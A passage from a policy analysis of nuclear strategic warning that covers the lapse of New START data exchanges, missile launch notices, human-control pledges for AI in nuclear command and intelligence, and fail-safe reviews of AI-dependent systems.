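Phua suggests asking four questions before acting on a warning from an AI system. Will others see the response? Can leaders reverse it if later information changes the assessment? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow their options before they understand what is happening? Phua also wants crisis procedures to distinguish internal alerts and reversible preparations from visible troop movements, public signals and promises to allies.

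These questions would help prevent an early, doubtful warning from leading straight to a dangerous step. Ordering another satellite image raises no concern under any of them. Sending submarines to sea is visible and takes days to reverse, and a public accusation is almost impossible to take back.

Announcing a step may be safer than hiding it if the other side is likely to notice it anyway. Perkovich treats secrecy as one sign that a nuclear move is serious, so an adversary that discovers a secret dispersal may be more alarmed than if it had received an explanation in advance.

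Phua cites the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and a 1995 incident to show the value of time to reassess. In 1995, Russian leaders had to decide whether a research rocket launched from Norway was an attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews, which shows that such notices work only if they reach the people monitoring for an attack. Both cases concern tactical warning, so they do not show how leaders would use several days.

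### Telling the other side what is normal

For 12 years the United States and Russia told each other a great deal about the routine of their long-range nuclear forces under New START. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* and the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describe what they exchanged.

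| Information | What it told the other side | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Databases exchanged every March and September | Numbers of deployed warheads, missiles, launchers and bombers, and details of their bases | Both sides stopped in early 2023 |
| Notices of changes in status or location | Which missiles and launchers had moved, and where | Russia stopped in February 2023, the United States in June |
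| Notice 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left Russia's Votkinsk factory, and again on arrival | When to watch for a routine shipment | Russia stopped in February 2023 |
| Up to 18 inspections a year | Whether the declared figures were accurate | Paused in March 2020 and never resumed |
| Notices of long-range missile launches | That a launch was a test | Continue under a 1988 agreement |
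| Notices of major strategic exercises | That unusual activity had an innocent explanation | The United States was still sending them in June 2023 under a 1989 agreement |

The United States and Russia had sent each other 23,609 notices under New START by April 7, 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. That is almost six a day since the treaty took effect. The article says they exchanged treaty data even after February 27, when Putin issued an order concerning Russia's nuclear forces days into the invasion of Ukraine. American analysts therefore had Russia's own figures to compare with their satellite pictures at a tense moment.

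New START expired on February 5, 2026, but most of the information exchanged under it had stopped three years earlier, after Russia suspended its participation. The expiry removed the legal limits on each arsenal and the obligation to resume the exchanges. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia says it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does. That may slow an arms race, but it gives analysts no information about which launchers have gone for repair.

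The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* predicts that planners without these exchanges will rely more on worst-case assumptions. It mainly discusses the size of arsenals, but an analyst with an old list of bases could also wrongly assume the worst about a single convoy.

Even when New START was working fully, its notices would not have explained the convoys that matter most for strategic warning in Europe, because the treaty did not track warheads after crews removed them from their launchers or cover non-strategic weapons. Most of the notices were meant to help each side check compliance, and the information they gave about normal activity was a useful by-product.

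#### How much would a notice help?

Suppose the rivals in the earlier crisis with defensive alerts had agreed to announce warhead convoys. Without such announcements, a suspicious movement in that crisis means about a 4.6 percent chance of attack.

Now suppose the rival announces 95 percent of its harmless movements and would cover a real attack with a false notice half the time. An announced movement then means about a 2.5 percent chance of attack, while an unannounced one means about 32 percent. With the notices, observers can worry less about most movements and focus on the unannounced ones.

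That benefit depends on how the rival behaves. If it would always cover a real attack with a false notice, an announced movement would carry about a 4.8 percent chance of attack, so the notice would not be reassuring. A frightened government might also stop announcing defensive movements so that its enemy would not learn where its launchers were going. If it announced only half of its harmless movements, and would again cover a real attack with a false notice half the time, the chance that an unannounced convoy meant attack would be the same 4.6 percent as before. Notices are therefore likely to work best in peacetime and early in a crisis.

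#### What remains

SIPRI records that Russia promised in February 2023 to keep exchanging launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In August 2026, Russia's foreign ministry said the country was still doing so, according to the Russian broadcaster RT. But ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023) reports that a Russian deputy foreign minister would not say whether the 1988 agreement covered every test that New START had covered.

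These notices mostly prevent false tactical warnings. Korotchenko, a Russian analyst, told TASS that they let early warning crews know in advance what a launch is. They can also help with strategic warning, because a launcher driving to a test site looks less alarming if a test is due. The 1989 agreement is more relevant to strategic warning because it covers exercises, which cause so many false alarms. But it covers only strategic exercises, so it would not oblige Russia to announce non-strategic nuclear drills like the ones it held in 2024.

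In August 2026, 41 countries called on every state to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile and space launches. Sputnik's *美国及另外40国呼吁对发射弹道导弹进行提前通报* (2026) lists what each notice should contain, including the class of missile, the planned time, the launch area and the direction. Popov's *США и еще 40 стран потребовали предупреждать о запусках ракет за сутки* (2026) reports that the countries also complained that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed the usual practice. They were probably referring to China's submarine launch in July.

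The United States, Britain and France were the only nuclear-armed states to sign the appeal. Russia's foreign ministry called it legally unsound and said it was meant for countries without such arrangements. The appeal would therefore make the most difference if China, which did not sign, accepted it.

Crisis hotlines have lasted better than the data exchanges. In June 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that its hotlines with the United States still worked, the Moscow broadcaster Moskva 24 reported. Hours after New START expired, the Pentagon announced that the two countries would restore a high-level military dialogue suspended in 2021, according to The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026). An officer who sees an unexplained convoy could use such a channel to ask about it, although a country preparing to attack would lie.

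On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps for managing those risks. Notices of exercises and warhead movements would be a sensible first step because they require no cuts in weapons, and China has refused to join disarmament negotiations while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the other two countries.

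#### Watching without threatening

In a crisis, a government that wants only warning could unilaterally avoid the more threatening methods of surveillance, such as flying drones near missile bases or breaking into command networks. It could make an exception when it urgently needed information that it could not get from satellites and existing intercepts. It would give up some evidence, particularly in places that satellites seldom pass over.

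Rivals could also agree on what to watch. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "cooperative technical means", in which countries would use satellites to count each other's missile launchers and monitor bombers without sending inspectors. This would replace some of the information lost with the end of New START. Counting launchers on agreed days would be safer than tracking them continuously, which would also show an attacker where to aim.

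### Do promises of human control reach the analysts?

Most promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons concern the launch decision, not the intelligence that leads up to it.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in a nonbinding statement that, in Shanahan's summary, AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. The U.S. defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A nonbinding UN General Assembly resolution adopted late in 2025 calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI. An intelligence agency could reasonably argue that none of these covers software for counting trucks at a depot.

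An older promise goes further because it also covers warnings. In a 2022 UN working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. General Cotton later used nearly the same wording. But the paper does not mention AI. Shanahan points out that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained similar wording, while the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

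Neither Cotton's promise nor the paper specifies what the human has to do. A promise that covered the analysts would have to specify this. Shanahan argues that leaders must also understand what part AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive. Two sentences in the specimen report would give them this information.

### Fail-safe reviews

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Isabelle Williams also finds human control insufficient. She writes that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and other work that could affect nuclear decisions. If leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, it is unclear what would count as meaningful human control.

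Williams calls on all countries with nuclear weapons to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are regular, independent checks of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment is central and that engineers can test the technology adequately, but Williams thinks those assumptions may no longer hold. People who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI.

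Such a review could find unplanned dependencies. For example, an intelligence agency might add a language model to its search tool to help with ordinary work, without noticing that the tool is also used to prepare the president's nuclear briefings. Reviewers would catch this only if they counted intelligence software among the "related systems", so governments should explicitly include it.

The main weakness is that findings will soon be out of date if reviewers return every few years and the agency replaces its model every few months. A major software change should therefore trigger a new test, even if the next review isn't due. Like other tests, a review also can't establish how often a system would be wrong in a nuclear crisis.

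### Would secrecy defeat these measures?

No government will let a rival inspect its intelligence software, so a promise about how analysts use AI is almost impossible to verify. A government could secretly break the promise by changing the software.

A government's internal rules don't need that kind of verification, because they benefit the government that adopts them. A country that recognizes that a convoy is harmless avoids a disastrous mistake even if its rival has no such rules. It is still exposed to the rival's mistakes, so it has a reason to share its rules. Officials could explain that a second team checks every warning but keep the evidence secret. Durkalec and colleagues similarly expect that measures governments take alone could reveal opportunities for cooperation.

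Notices are easier to verify when they concern large objects such as missiles. With advance notice from Votkinsk, American analysts knew when to look for a missile shipment and could check it by satellite. The United States also judged, without inspections, that Russia might have slightly exceeded the treaty's warhead limit during 2024. But satellites cannot see inside a covered truck, so notices of warhead movements would be harder to check.

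Secrecy also complicates reporting within a government, because recording where evidence came from might reveal an agent's identity to more people. A report could instead say only that the source was an agent with direct access who had not seen the satellite picture. Leaders would then know that the sources were independent, and only the team checking the evidence would need to know more.

### Could caution delay a true warning?

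Checks take time that an attacker could use. In the earlier example of faster analysis, leaders had 11.5 hours of lead time if preparations became visible 24 hours before an attack. A four-hour check before the briefing would cut that to 7.5 hours. If preparations became visible less than 16.5 hours before an attack, the warning would arrive too late.

Leaders can avoid most of this delay by receiving the warning at once, marked as unchecked, while the second team works. They can order another picture and arrange a call during those four hours. The check would delay only the visible or hard-to-reverse steps. It should have a deadline, after which leaders can decide without it.

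Phua accepts that delay may be too dangerous in some crises. Holding bombers and extra submarines back for four hours would add little risk for a country with submarines already on patrol, because it could retaliate anyway. A country whose whole nuclear force sits in a few garrisons could lose it in that time. Such a country has the most reason to act on a doubtful warning, and its leaders may not follow a rule written in peacetime. Making some of its forces harder to destroy would do more than such a rule, because its leaders could then wait for the second team at less risk.
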